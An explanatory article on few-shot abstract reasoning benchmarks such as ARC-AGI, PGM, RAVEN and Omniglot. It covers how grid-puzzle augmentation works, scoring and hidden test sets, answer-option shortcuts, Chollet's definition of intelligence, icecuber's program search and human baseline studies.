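# Few-shot abstract reasoning tests for AI and the role of data augmentation

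## How the tests work and what augmentation does to a puzzle

Few-shot abstract reasoning tests measure whether an AI system can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few worked examples and apply it to a new case. The best known are the ARC-AGI puzzles (Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence), which François Chollet introduced in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). The original ARC-AGI-1 and the harder ARC-AGI-2 (2025) consist of puzzles on coloured grids. ARC-AGI-3 (2026) consists of interactive games and has its own score, RHAE, which compares the number of actions a system takes with a human baseline.

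Data augmentation means making altered copies of existing data, here by rotating a puzzle's grids or swapping its colours. It has raised scores on the grid puzzles a good deal, and it has also made those scores harder to interpret.

### A puzzle in digits

A puzzle file stores each grid as rows of digits, with each digit standing for a colour. The matching of colours to digits is arbitrary, according to the *Official Guide* from ARC Prize, the nonprofit foundation that runs the tests. In the invented puzzle below, 0 is the empty background.

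```
              input      output

pair 1        0 3 0      0 0 0
              0 0 0      0 0 0
              0 0 0      0 3 0

pair 2        2 0 0      0 0 0
              0 0 5      0 0 0
              0 0 0      2 0 5

pair 3        0 0 0      0 0 0
              4 0 0      0 0 0
              0 1 0      4 1 0

test          0 0 6      ?
              0 7 0
              8 0 0
```

The whole puzzle is one task, with a single rule to infer. Each of the three solved examples is a demonstration pair, and the grid without an answer is the test input.

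Pair 1 alone fits several rules. The 3 might move down two rows, the grid might flip upside down, or the 3 might fall until it reaches the bottom. Pair 2 rules out the first two, because the 5 starts in the middle row and moves down by one; a flip would have left it where it was. In pair 3 the 1 is already at the bottom and stays there. Colours never change and no cell leaves its column, so the remaining simple rule is that every coloured cell falls to the bottom row. In the test input the 6 drops two rows, the 7 drops one and the 8 stays, which gives a bottom row of 8 7 6 under two empty rows.

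Real tasks look much like this but are usually larger. Grids run from 1×1 to 30×30 cells with up to ten colours. *On the Measure of Intelligence* reports an average of 3.3 demonstration pairs per task and, usually, a single test input. Most ARC-AGI-1 tasks can be solved with a single transformation, such as "objects fall down", according to *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025). The newer ARC-AGI-2 puzzles tend to combine several interacting rules, such as cropping a grid to a frame, rescaling the coloured shapes and fitting them into matching holes.

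### Scoring

A solver has to choose the answer grid's height and width as well as the value of every cell. Scoring is by exact match, so a solver that moved the 6 down one row instead of two would score zero, even though seven of its nine cells would be right. Some teams track the share of correct cells, but it doesn't count toward contest scores. Exact match makes lucky guesses very unlikely, since even a 3×3 grid has a billion possible fillings.

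Under the pass@2 rule, a solver may submit two grids for each test input, and the input counts as solved if either grid is exactly right. The 2019 rules allowed three attempts, to cover slight ambiguities and mistakes in filling in the grid. Demonstrations can be ambiguous because they don't cover every case. None of the pairs above has two coloured cells in the same column, so they don't show whether the upper cell would land on top of the lower one or disappear. Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, describes a puzzle about stamping a pattern onto a grid, whose demonstrations don't show what happens when a stamp overhangs the edge. Land's solver got the point by submitting one grid for each interpretation.

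Published percentages are not always calculated the same way for tasks with more than one test input. The 2019 rule gave credit only if all the answers were right, whereas the contest rule in ARC Prize's guide gives half credit for one out of two. On the 120 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2, Land's solver scored 76.1% with partial credit but solved only 86 tasks (72%) completely.

### Public, semi-private and private sets

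| Set | Who has access | ARC-AGI-1 tasks | ARC-AGI-2 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | Everyone | 400 | 1,000 |
| Public evaluation | Everyone | 400 | 120 |
| Semi-private evaluation | ARC Prize, and the companies whose models it tests over the internet | 100 | 120 |
| Private evaluation | A few trusted parties; contest entries run on it offline | 100 | 120 |

A few-shot abstract reasoning test only works if its rules are unfamiliar to the system taking it. Once a puzzle is public, a developer can solve it by hand and write the solution into a program, or the puzzle and its answer can end up in a model's training data, which is called contamination. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* gives an early measure of the effect. The program icecuber, which won the first ARC contest in 2020, scored 39% on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 17% on the semi-private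 ones. The language model Claude 3.5 scored 21% and 14%, while a method by Ryan Greenblatt scored about the same on both sets, at 42% and 43%.

Icecuber's drop is partly due to overfitting and partly due to the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 being easier than the semi-private ones. ARC Prize allows for this by treating public and semi-private scores as consistent if they are within 10 percentage points of each other. Icecuber's gap was 22 points. For ARC-AGI-2 the tolerance is 3 points, because the designers tested the puzzles on people and used the results to match the difficulty of the three evaluation sets.

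Hiding puzzles reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it. To test a commercial model, ARC Prize has to send semi-private puzzles to the company that runs it. The company must agree to keep no data, but ARC Prize concedes that some puzzles may leak over time. Even when puzzles are fully private, scores reveal some information about them. Four contests between 2020 and 2024 scored entries on the same 100 private tasks, and Chollet and colleagues estimate that entrants received about 10,000 scores in all. An entrant who changes one component of a program and sees the score rise by two points learns a little about the hidden puzzles.

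### Altered copies and what they preserve

Here is the falling puzzle again, after a quarter turn clockwise of every grid in it.

```
              input      output

pair 1        0 0 0      0 0 0
              0 0 3      3 0 0
              0 0 0      0 0 0

pair 2        0 0 2      2 0 0
              0 0 0      0 0 0
              0 5 0      5 0 0

pair 3        0 4 0      4 0 0
              1 0 0      1 0 0
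              0 0 0      0 0 0

test          8 0 0      ?
              0 7 0
              0 0 6
```

Coloured cells now slide to the left edge. This puzzle is different but just as coherent, and rotating its answer (a left-hand column of 8, 7, 6) back a quarter turn gives the original answer. An altered copy whose answer can be converted back like this is called a view of the puzzle.

The general reason is short. Call the original rule *f* and the alteration *t*, and suppose that *t* has an inverse *t*⁻¹ that undoes it. The altered puzzle then follows the rule *t* ∘ *f* ∘ *t*⁻¹: undo the alteration, apply the old rule, alter the result. The altered input *t*(*x*) leads to the altered output *t*(*f*(*x*)), as it should. Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann (2025), in *Product of Experts with LLMs*, state the requirement in terms of probability. For a puzzle *p*, a candidate answer *s* and an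 alteration φ,

P(*s* | *p*) = P(φ(*s*) | φ(*p*)).

The equation means that an answer should be exactly as probable for the original puzzle as its altered version is for the altered puzzle. This is an assumption, and it could fail where the demonstrations are ambiguous and the solver has to guess the designer's habits, for instance that things fall downwards more often than sideways.

Three kinds of alteration are standard. Rotations and reflections give eight versions of any grid, counting the unaltered one. For the falling puzzle these eight amount to only four different rules (fall down, left, up or right), because a left-right mirror image of falling down is still falling down. Colour permutation replaces each colour with another throughout the puzzle. With the background fixed, nine colours remain, and there are 9! = 362,880 ways to permute them. Finally, three demonstration pairs can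 stand in 3! = 6 orders. Reordering changes no grid at all, but it can matter to a model that receives the pairs as one long sequence. Together:

8 × 9! × 3! = 17,418,240.

All of these copies are distinct because the puzzle uses eight of the nine colours. Puzzles with fewer colours have fewer distinct copies. One with three colours has 9 × 8 × 7 = 504 different recolourings and at most 24,192 copies. All 17 million versions of this puzzle use the same idea, cells falling to an edge, so they give a solver no examples of other ideas such as counting.

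Each copy preserves the relations that the rule depends on. Neighbouring cells remain neighbours, shapes keep their size, and a cell inside an enclosure stays inside. The rule stays consistent across pairs only if the whole puzzle is changed in the same way. If only pair 2 is rotated, pairs 1 and 3 show cells falling while pair 2 shows them sliding left. A rule could still fit all three, such as one in which cells marked 2 and 5 move left while those marked 1, 3 and 4 move down, but a solver couldn't use it to decide what to do with cells marked 6, 7 and 8.

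Land encountered this problem when considering rotated and mirrored pairs as extra examples for checking candidate programs. Those pairs would have been wrong for any puzzle with gravity. Recoloured pairs were safer but not much use, since a program that overfits the original pairs will usually pass the recoloured ones too. Informative extra examples need new inputs with correct outputs, and producing those outputs requires already knowing the rule. Earlier, *Unraveling the ARC Puzzle* (2023) had warned that even a change of colour or orientation could drastically alter an ARC problem. The warning is right about a change to part of a puzzle, and right that rotation changes the rule, but a change applied to every grid can be reversed.

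Shifting and rescaling are riskier. Suppose each 3×3 grid of the falling puzzle is placed somewhere inside a 5×5 grid, with background filling the rest. The cells now stop in mid-air, where the border used to be. If the position varies from pair to pair, so does the row where they stop, and nothing in the grid shows why. The remedy is to keep the border visible. In *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026) shift training grids at random within a 30×30 canvas, but they fill the unused area with a symbol distinct from all ten colours and mark where the grid ends.

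Doubling the resolution, so that each cell becomes a 2×2 block, can complicate rules that relate counts to lengths. For example, under the rule "draw a bar as long as the number of coloured cells", three cells give a bar of length 3. After doubling, there are twelve coloured cells and a bar six long and two thick, so the rule becomes "draw a bar half as long as the number of coloured cells, and two thick". A rule still exists, as the formula above guarantees for any reversible alteration, but it is no longer the sort of simple rule a puzzle designer would choose. Doubling also pushes any grid more than 15 cells wide or high past the 30-cell limit.

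### Four uses of the copies

Most of the systems that use altered copies are built on language models, which are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of a text. A grid can be written as text using digits. In *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) distinguish two ways of using such a model on a puzzle. Transduction means predicting the output grid directly from the demonstration pairs and the test input. Induction means writing a rule, usually as a short computer program, and then running it on the test input. A program can be checked against the demonstration pairs and discarded if it fails, although about 9% of the sampled programs that reproduced every demonstration still gave a wrong test answer. A directly predicted grid cannot be checked this way, which is one reason altered copies have mattered most for transduction.

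The simplest use of augmentation is to enlarge the training data before any test begins. Shakhvalieva and colleagues expand each puzzle into 1,000 copies. At this stage, the changes need not preserve a puzzle's rule. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) sometimes altered only the inputs or only the outputs of a training puzzle. Turning only the outputs of the falling puzzle clockwise, for example, changes the rule to "fall, then turn", which makes it a new puzzle.

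A system can also train on altered copies during the test. In test-time training, it updates the model's weights on a puzzle's demonstration pairs before answering. Three pairs are very little to learn from, so the system uses altered copies to turn them into a few hundred examples. This uses no hidden answers, because the demonstration pairs are part of the question.

A system may instead leave the model unchanged and give it several altered versions of the same puzzle. The system then converts each answer back to the original orientation and colours and takes a vote. This works only if the alteration can be reversed on the answer as well as the question. Akyürek and colleagues therefore included shifts of up to four cells and doubled resolution in their test-time training, but used only rotations and flips when collecting answers for the vote.

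The last use of augmentation is to check whether a solver has learned the rule. A solver that has learned the falling rule should also solve the sideways version, so if its answers disagree between views, that is a sign that something other than the rule is affecting them. Franzen and colleagues allow for such inconsistency in their method, because a language model may assign an answer a high probability in one orientation and a low probability in another, although the true probabilities are equal.

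Researchers can look for the same weakness without altering the puzzles. *BDH-CQ* (2026) reports a solver's results on 160 tasks from ConceptARC, a collection of ARC-style puzzles grouped by concept. Each task has three test inputs. The solver got 78% of the test inputs right but 59% of the tasks, and on 52 tasks it solved one or two of the three inputs. One rule covers all three inputs, so the solver did not apply it consistently on those 52 tasks, but the counts don't show whether it had the wrong rule or made mistakes applying the right one. *PotARCin* (2026) compares the program a model gives to define a puzzle's rule with the model's other answers on the same puzzle. On one exercise that used ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and required exact grids, the two agreed in 75% of cases for Claude 4.6 Opus, 77% for GPT-5.4 and 87% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These rates include cases where the program was wrong,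 and in those cases a disagreement is little evidence of whether the model used the right rule.

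## Shortcuts in earlier puzzle sets and the design of ARC, to 2020

Before ARC, researchers often tested abstract reasoning in machines with versions of Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test that the psychologist John C. Raven developed in the 1930s. A typical item is a 3×3 arrangement of pictures with the last one missing. The first row might show one, two and three triangles, the second row the same numbers of squares, and the third row one circle, two circles and a gap. The test-taker picks the missing picture from eight options. Yang and Kunda explain in *Computational Models of Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* (2023) that scores on the test correlate closely with scores on other intelligence tests. But Raven's tests contain only about 100 items, far too few to train a neural network, so researchers wrote programs to generate new ones.

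### A million generated matrices

*Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks* (Barrett, Hill and colleagues, 2018) introduced Procedurally Generated Matrices (PGM), with 1.2 million training questions, 20,000 validation questions and 200,000 test questions. A program builds each puzzle from one to four of 29 ingredients, each combining a relation, a kind of object and an attribute. For example, "progression, shape, colour" produces a puzzle in which the shade of the shapes changes step by step along a row or column.

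The best network, which Barrett and colleagues designed to compare the pictures in pairs, got 62.6% of the test questions right. ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, got 42.0%, and random guessing would give 12.5%.

Those test questions used the same 29 ingredients as the training questions. Barrett and colleagues also tried keeping some material out of training. When the network trained on the lower half of the range of sizes and colours and was tested on the upper half, its accuracy was 17.2%. When it trained on rules about the colour of lines but not the colour of shapes, it scored 12.5% on questions with rules about the colour of shapes, which is no better than guessing. Barrett and colleagues point out that a person who could apply a rule to the colour of lines would almost certainly be able to apply it to the colour of shapes. The 62.6% therefore depended heavily on practice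 with one narrow family of puzzles.

Practice helps people too. In informal trials on 18 of the questions, people with a lot of experience of such tests could score above 80%, while newcomers often did badly. Barrett and colleagues declined to give a human baseline because people and networks differ so much in their preparation for the test.

They also trained a network on the eight answer options without the matrix. Random guessing would score 12.5%, but the network scored 22.4%, so the options contained clues to the answer.

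### Answering without seeing the question

The clues were much stronger in RAVEN, a set of generated matrices that Zhang and colleagues published in 2019. RAVEN has more varied layouts than PGM, with seven arrangements that include a single shape in the centre, a 3×3 grid of shapes and one shape inside another. Every puzzle has four rules, which govern the number or position of the shapes, their type, their size and their colour.

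In 2021, Hu et al. and Benny et al. separately reported that networks could solve RAVEN puzzles with the matrix hidden. Yang and Kunda put the networks' accuracy at between 70% and over 90%, and hiding the matrix sometimes gave a better score than showing it.

The cause was how RAVEN's program made the wrong options. It made each of the seven by changing one attribute of the right answer. Here is an invented set of options made the same way, with three attributes for simplicity.

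| Option | Shape | Size | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | square | large | black |
| B | triangle | small | black |
| C | triangle | large | white |
| D | triangle | large | black |
| E | circle | large | black |
| F | triangle | medium | black |
| G | triangle | large | grey |
| H | pentagon | large | black |

Five of the eight shapes are triangles, six are large and six are black. Only D is a large black triangle, so it can be identified as the answer without seeing the matrix. This works because each wrong option differs from D in only one feature, so D shares the most features with the other options.

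Near misses were used because, in principle, they require a solver to work out every rule to be sure of the answer. A solver that overlooks the colour rule, for example, can't choose between C, D and G. But a network trained only to pick the right option can learn to count attributes instead of using the rules, if that works just as well.

Hu and colleagues repaired the set by keeping the matrices and generating new options. Their program picks three attributes, chooses one alternative value for each, and uses all 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. In the example above, these might be triangle or square, large or small, and black or white. Each value then appears in exactly four options, so counting gives no clue. Benny and colleagues instead generated the options one at a time by altering a randomly chosen earlier option. With either repair, the accuracy of networks that saw only the options fell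 below 20%. Yang and Kunda suspect that Benny and colleagues' method still leaves a faint pattern, which a solver could learn over many puzzles.

The repair raised the scores of some solvers that first generate the missing picture and then choose the option closest to it. Shi, Li and Xue (2024) report in *Towards Generative Abstract Reasoning* that PrAE scored 80.0% on the original RAVEN and 85.7% on the repaired version, while ALANS went from 54.3% to 62.8%. A likely reason is that the repaired set's wrong options are further from the right answer. In the original set, all seven are one change away, so a small error in the generated picture can lead to the wrong choice. In the repaired set, four of the seven are two or three changes away. A multiple-choice score thus depends on the wrong options as well as on the solver, and Shi and colleagues regard generating the answer as a better test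 of whether a solver has understood the rules.

### Rotated characters as new classes

Augmentation entered few-shot learning through work on handwritten characters. Omniglot contains 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, with each character drawn by 20 people. In its best-known task, a system sees one drawing of an unfamiliar character and must find another drawing of the same character among 20 candidates.

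In ordinary image recognition, a rotated copy keeps its label, because a photograph of a cat turned on its side still shows a cat. *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (2016) instead rotated Omniglot characters by multiples of 90 degrees and counted each rotated character as a new class, which quadrupled the number of characters available for training. *Towards a Neural Statistician* (2016) added mirror images. The practice is reasonable to the extent that a rotated letter looks like a letter from some other alphabet, as *Task Augmentation by Rotating for Meta-Learning* (2020) argues. It is doubtful when the rotated drawing still looks like the original, as an X does after a quarter turn, because the network is then trained to tell apart two classes that are the same character.

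In *The Omniglot challenge*, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019) measured the effect with a prototypical network, a leading few-shot method at the time. Its test error rate fell from 13.7% when trained on the original 964 characters to 6.0% when trained on 3,856 classes, including the rotated ones. Part of that improvement may have come from using 60 candidates instead of 20 in each training exercise, which the larger set also allowed.

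People made errors on at most 4.5% of the questions. Lake and colleagues' program, Bayesian Program Learning, has built-in assumptions about how pen strokes make up characters, and it made errors on 3.3% without training on any rotated classes. When trained on only five alphabets, its error rate was still about 4%, while the network's rose to about 30%. Lake and colleagues called the rotated classes "more problematic" than other augmentation, such as stretching or shifting an image. Stretching roughly mimics something human vision already does, but most people learn only one or a few alphabets, so adding thousands of classes makes the training less like human learning.

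### Buying skill

The network and Bayesian Program Learning both did well on Omniglot, but the network had extra training data and Bayesian Program Learning had knowledge that its authors built in. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet argued that most AI testing doesn't account for this kind of help.

His argument starts from the difference between a skill and the ability to acquire skills. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it, and could presumably learn other things. The same inference doesn't work for a chess program, because its skill may come entirely from its developers. In the 1960s, for example, T. G. Evans wrote a program that solved geometric analogy questions from intelligence tests, using methods he had worked out himself.

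Chollet describes two ways to "buy" skill, which are building in prior knowledge of the task (priors) and supplying more training data. With enough data, even a lookup table could play a video game well. It would store a huge number of situations with a good move for each, and handle a new situation by finding the most similar one in storage, but it would be unable to learn any other game. Chollet's real example is OpenAI Five, a system that trained on 45,000 years' worth of play at the video game Dota 2 and beat top players. It played a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters out of more than 100. Within days of the public getting access to it, players below champion level found ways to beat it reliably.

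The important ability on this view is generalisation, which means handling situations that differ from earlier ones. Chollet distinguishes several levels. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible continuation doesn't generalise at all, since nothing in the game is new to it. Local generalisation means handling new examples of a familiar task, as when an image classifier trained on cats and dogs recognises a cat in a new photograph. Broad generalisation covers a whole category of related tasks, including situations the developers did not foresee. A robot that could make coffee in any kitchen would qualify. Extreme generalisation extends to entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019 Chollet knew of no examples outside biology. The PGM results fit the local level, because the network handled new questions of a familiar kind but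 failed when the attributes were new.

Chollet proposes to measure developer-aware generalisation, which means performance on tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen before. The developers' experience matters because an engineer could study a hundred puzzles and write a rule for each. The puzzles would then be new to the program when it first runs, even though the engineer had already seen them all.

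### The formula

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns priors and experience into skill at new tasks. The paper makes this precise with algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. With slightly simplified symbols, the formula is:

*I* = Avg [ *ω* · *θ* · Σ *p* · *GD* / (*P* + *E*) ]

The average covers a chosen range of tasks, which Chollet calls the scope. The sum covers every possible course of training that brings the system up to the required skill. The table explains the terms and applies them to two invented systems learning one task. The shortest program that performs this task well enough is 100 bits long.

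| Term | Meaning | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ω* · *θ* | Value of the task times the required level of skill | 1 | 1 |
| *p* | Probability of each successful course of training | 1 in total | 1 in total |
| *P* (priors) | Share of the solution present in the system before training | 20 bits: 0.2 | 70 bits: 0.7 |
| *E* (experience) | Share that the training examples add | 20 bits: 0.2 | 10 bits: 0.1 |
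| *GD* (generalisation difficulty) | Share still missing, given the system's starting state and the simplest program that fits the training examples | 60 bits: 0.6 | 20 bits: 0.2 |
| Result | *GD* / (*P* + *E*) | 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 | 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 |

(The three shares add up to 100 bits to keep the example simple. In general they need not.)

Both systems end up equally skilled, but A's result is six times as high because it started with less prior knowledge and had to go further beyond its examples. B's prior knowledge lowers its result in two ways, by raising *P* and by lowering *GD*. If A reached the required skill in only half of its possible courses of training, *p* would total 0.5 and its result would fall to 0.75. Experience counts toward *E* only when it is relevant to the task and new to the system, so repetitions add to *E* only for a slow learner that still needs them.

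Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty, the least intuitive term, with points on a line. Suppose the training examples are −0.75, labelled false, and 0.15, labelled true. The simplest program that fits them is "true if the number is above zero". The test point, −0.1, is labelled true, so this program gets it wrong. A longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right, since −0.1 is closer to 0.15 than to −0.75. Generalisation difficulty measures how much has to be added to the simplest program that fits the training examples to get one that also passes the test. If the simplest program already passes, the difficulty is zero.

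The choice of scope is partly a matter of values, and Chollet picks tasks that matter to people. He argues that human intelligence is itself specialised. For example, people are good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points, but do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest.

Nobody can calculate the formula's value for a real system. No general procedure exists for finding the length of the shortest program that does a job. Finding a short program gives only an upper bound on that length, and because the formula subtracts and divides such lengths, the errors could push the result either way. A person's starting state is also unknown, and Chollet concedes that fully quantifying prior knowledge would be impractical even for comparing machines. The scope may contain infinitely many tasks, and the weights *ω* are subjective. Chollet advises comparing only systems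 with similar priors, and he suggests a computable approximation of the formula as a goal for researchers.

Chollet presented the definition as one useful option among many. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that tests based on the definition may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle.

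### From the definition to ARC

ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1, tries to control priors and experience through the design of the test instead of calculating them.

People made ARC's tasks by hand, and each task has its own rule. Chollet considered it a weakness to generate tasks with a program, because somebody has to write the program, so it is probably fairly simple. A developer who reconstructed it could solve every task it produces. PGM is open to this because its questions are built from 29 ingredients, and its million training questions also let a developer achieve skill through large amounts of data.

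ARC limits a system's experience by giving only a few demonstration pairs per task. Chollet also wanted tasks that "do not lend themselves well to artificially generating new data". ARC met that aim only partly, since anyone can make altered copies of a puzzle. Michael Hodel later wrote programs that produce unlimited new examples of all 400 training tasks (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2024*, 2025).

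To put people and machines on a similar footing, ARC assumes only core knowledge, a set of basic notions that developmental psychologists believe people have from birth or acquire very early. For ARC, Chollet lists four groups:

- **Objects.** Cells that touch or share a colour can form an object, which persists when noise or another object partly covers it. Objects can also affect each other by contact. In one task a diagonal line bounces off an obstacle.
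- **Goals.** Some grids look like the start and end of a purposeful action, such as a line that takes an efficient path to a target.
- **Numbers.** Tasks involve counting, comparing and sorting, with quantities up to about ten. One asks for the object that appears most often.
- **Geometry.** This includes symmetry, rotation, scaling, and being inside or outside a boundary.

ARC excludes language, pictures of real things and learned symbols such as arrows. Chollet acknowledged that psychologists had not settled which knowledge is innate and that ARC might not capture such knowledge well.

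Solvers draw the output grid themselves, so there are no wrong options to contain clues. The RAVEN shortcut was discovered after ARC's release, so it cannot have prompted this choice, but PGM had already shown that options can leak information. A solver could still exploit other regularities, for instance if many tasks share similar rules.

Finally, ARC has a hidden test set, which makes developer-aware generalisation measurable. The original release had 200 private tasks besides the 400 training and 400 public evaluation tasks. Developers could use the training tasks to try out their systems and to teach a program core knowledge, but Chollet thought a solver shouldn't strictly need them. He expected people to solve the tasks without practice, and each task had been solved by at least one of three people with high IQs.

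These controls are incomplete because an ARC score includes no deduction for priors or experience. Chollet wrote that developers should not use such a test on systems with more extensive priors than it assumes, but the scoring rule doesn't enforce this. A program trained on a million similar puzzles gets the same credit for a correct grid as one trained on none. Hiding the test tasks stops developers from preparing for particular puzzles, but they can still train a program on puzzles of the same kind.

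Chollet listed other weaknesses in ARC. It had no measure of how much generalisation each task requires, and he suggested estimating this from human results. With only 1,000 tasks, some of which might overlap in their ideas, it could contain shortcuts he had missed, and he planned public contests partly to find them. The all-or-nothing scoring was also crude. He would have preferred a test in which the solver asks for new inputs, proposes answers and gets feedback until it is reliably right, with a score based on how much feedback it needed.

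There was also no evidence in 2019 that ARC scores predict anything else. Chollet suggested that a program as good as people at ARC could learn a wide range of human tasks from a handful of demonstrations. He based this on the fact that people's scores on similar intelligence tests predict their performance on other mental tasks. But that correlation comes from people, and his own argument about chess gives a reason to doubt that it carries over to machines. He called the claim highly speculative and compared it to the psychologist Allen Newell's hope in 1973 that progress in computer chess would lead to broad cognitive abilities. Reasoning models have since come close to the maximum score on ARC-AGI-1, as *PotARCin* notes, so researchers can now test the claim.

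## Program search, human scores and early language models, 2020 to 2023

The first contest on ARC took place in 2020 on Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions. It drew 913 teams and had a prize pool of $20,000, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Entries ran on 100 hidden tasks and could submit three grids for each test input. Johan Sokrates Wind, who competed as icecuber, won with a score of 20.6% using a program that involved no machine learning.

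### How icecuber searched

Wind wrote a library of 42 operations by hand. Each takes a grid and returns another, for instance by cropping it or filling in an object. Some have several variants, such as "erase a colour", which has one for each of the ten colours, and counting all the variants gives 142. *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (Bober-Irizar and Banerjee, 2024) describes how the program combined them.

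The program applied every operation to the starting grids, then every operation to each of the results, and so on up to four operations deep. Its 142 operations can form 142⁴, or about 407 million, chains of exactly four, but many of these lead to the same grids. For example, rotating a grid by 180 degrees twice restores it. The program did not search again from a result it already had, but it could still end up with ten million different results for a single task.

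The program ran each chain on all the inputs of a task at once, including the test input. If a chain turned every demonstration input into the right output, its result for the test input became a candidate answer. In the falling puzzle from the first section, an operation that drops every coloured cell to the bottom row would succeed in one step. If the library had no such operation, and no chain of four operations had the same effect, these chains could not solve the puzzle.

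A chain also can't combine two results. If the right output shows a shape together with its mirror image, one chain can produce the shape and another the mirror image, but neither can produce both. When no chain fitted exactly, the program could overlay partial results, treating the background as transparent. It picked the pieces that best matched the cells still unexplained. It then ranked its candidates by complexity and submitted the top three.

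Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) report in *The ConceptARC Benchmark* that both icecuber and the runner-up solved more tasks by also using altered copies of the demonstrations, for example with the grids flipped along the diagonal or the colours remapped. A diagonal flip turns rows into columns, so an operation written for columns can handle a puzzle about rows. The copies gave the search more ways to succeed, but neither program learned from them.

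Enlarging the library was a hard way to overcome its limits, because doubling it to 284 variants would multiply the number of four-step chains by 16. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee tried to narrow the search with a neural network that predicts which operations a task needs. This cut the number of programs tried before finding a solution about tenfold, but their system still solved only 70 of the 400 public training tasks and 18 of the 400 public evaluation tasks, compared with 209 and 160 for Icecuber. On ten further tasks, the guided search found programs that fitted every demonstration but gave the wrong test answer.

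Bober-Irizar and Banerjee suggest that icecuber did so well on the public evaluation tasks partly because Wind based the library on his own solutions to 100 of them. In Chollet's terms, much of the skill came from the developer's prior knowledge. Wind wrote, "I don't feel like my solution itself brings us closer to AGI".

### What all the entries solved together

The runner-up, which searched with a different library of 50 operations, scored 19%. Combining it with icecuber gave about 31%, so the two programs solved at most about nine of the same tasks. Chollet and colleagues later found that 49% of the hidden tasks had been solved by at least one entry in the contest.

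No entrant could have scored 49% just by pooling the entries, because they would have needed to know which entry to trust on each task. But the figure suggests that nearly half of the hidden tasks were within reach of brute-force search, so better engineering could raise the score a long way without any new idea about reasoning. Chollet and colleagues concluded that many of the tasks gave little information about progress towards general intelligence. Land notes that the designers of ARC-AGI-2 removed or redesigned tasks that were too easy to solve by brute-force search.

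Some of the 49% may also reflect repeated attempts at the same hidden tasks. The 100 tasks that gave entrants feedback during the contest also decided the final ranking, as a contestant complained in Weights & Biases' *Thoughts on the ARC benchmark*. Entrants could submit three times a day for three months, and *Formal Fields* (2020) argues that by the end the tasks "were not really unseen". Wind reported spending time guessing which ideas the hidden tasks might contain so that he could add them to his library. The pooled figure doesn't separate gains from such tuning from what the search methods could do on new tasks.

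### How well people do

Chollet had designed all the tasks himself, so they might have been nearly as hard for ordinary people as for the programs. *Fast and flexible* (Johnson, Vong and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 95 people recruited online. Each person was given ten tasks from a pool of 40, with three attempts at each task and feedback on whether each attempt was right. The average success rate per task was 83.8%, and every task was solved by at least one person. Icecuber solved 57.5% of the same 40 tasks.

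Those 40 tasks were easier than ARC as a whole. They all came from the public training set, and Johnson and colleagues excluded any with more than one test input or an output larger than 15×15. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) covered all 800 public tasks with 1,729 online participants. Most participants received five tasks, and about ten or twelve people attempted each task. They again had three attempts with feedback and were scored only on the first test input.

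| | Training tasks | Evaluation tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average success, one attempt | 59.9% | 47.8% |
| Average success, two attempts | 72.6% | 60.2% |
| Average success, three attempts | 76.2% | 64.2% |
| Solved by at least one person | 395 of 400 | 395 of 400 |

About a quarter of the participants in the evaluation half of the study dropped out. The three-attempt average would be 55.9% if they had failed every task they skipped, and 68.9% if they had solved every one. LeGris and colleagues consider both extremes unrealistic.

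The table is consistent with both the claim that humans solve practically 100% of ARC and the claim that the average person solves about 60% of the evaluation tasks. In the first claim, a task counts as solved if anyone solved it, whereas the second averages over everyone who tried. If ten people each have an independent 64% chance of solving a task, the chance that they all fail is 0.36¹⁰, or about 1 in 27,000. Even if only one person in four can solve a task, a group of ten will include at least one solver 94% of the time. The ten tasks that nobody solved aren't necessarily impossible, since so few people tried each one.

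LeGris and colleagues call this the difference between competence and performance. The pooled figure is good evidence that people without special training can solve the tasks, which test designers need to know. The average depends on circumstances such as pay and motivation. A third of the participants solved every evaluation task they tried, and a sixth solved none.

The average human score is the fairer figure to compare with a single AI system. Icecuber's 20.6% is best compared with an individual's score, and the 98.8% of tasks solved by at least one person with the contest's pooled 49%, although these figures come from different sets of tasks. ARC-AGI-2 also uses a pooled standard, since at least two people had to solve each evaluation task within two attempts.

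On evaluation tasks, a second attempt raised people's success rate from 47.8% to 60.2%, and that of Greenblatt's method, which had the language model GPT-4o write thousands of programs per task, from 38.5% to 42.0%. People knew that their first answer was wrong before they tried again, whereas Greenblatt's method chose its answers by a vote among its programs, without being told whether the first was right. LeGris and colleagues take the larger human gain as a sign that people are better at correcting themselves, but this difference in feedback further complicates the comparison.

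People's mistakes often show that they understood part of the rule. In one task from the 2021 study, the solver must line up red and yellow objects with a blue one. The most common wrong answers had the right shapes and colours and were correctly aligned in one direction. Icecuber's wrong answers to the same task stretched some of the shapes, and one shape seemed to wrap around the edge of the grid. In the larger study, about 30% of people's wrong grids had the wrong height or width, compared with 8% for Greenblatt's method. Nearly a tenth of people's wrong grids were copies of a grid already on the screen, most often the test input, which Moskvichev and colleagues interpret as a sign of giving up.

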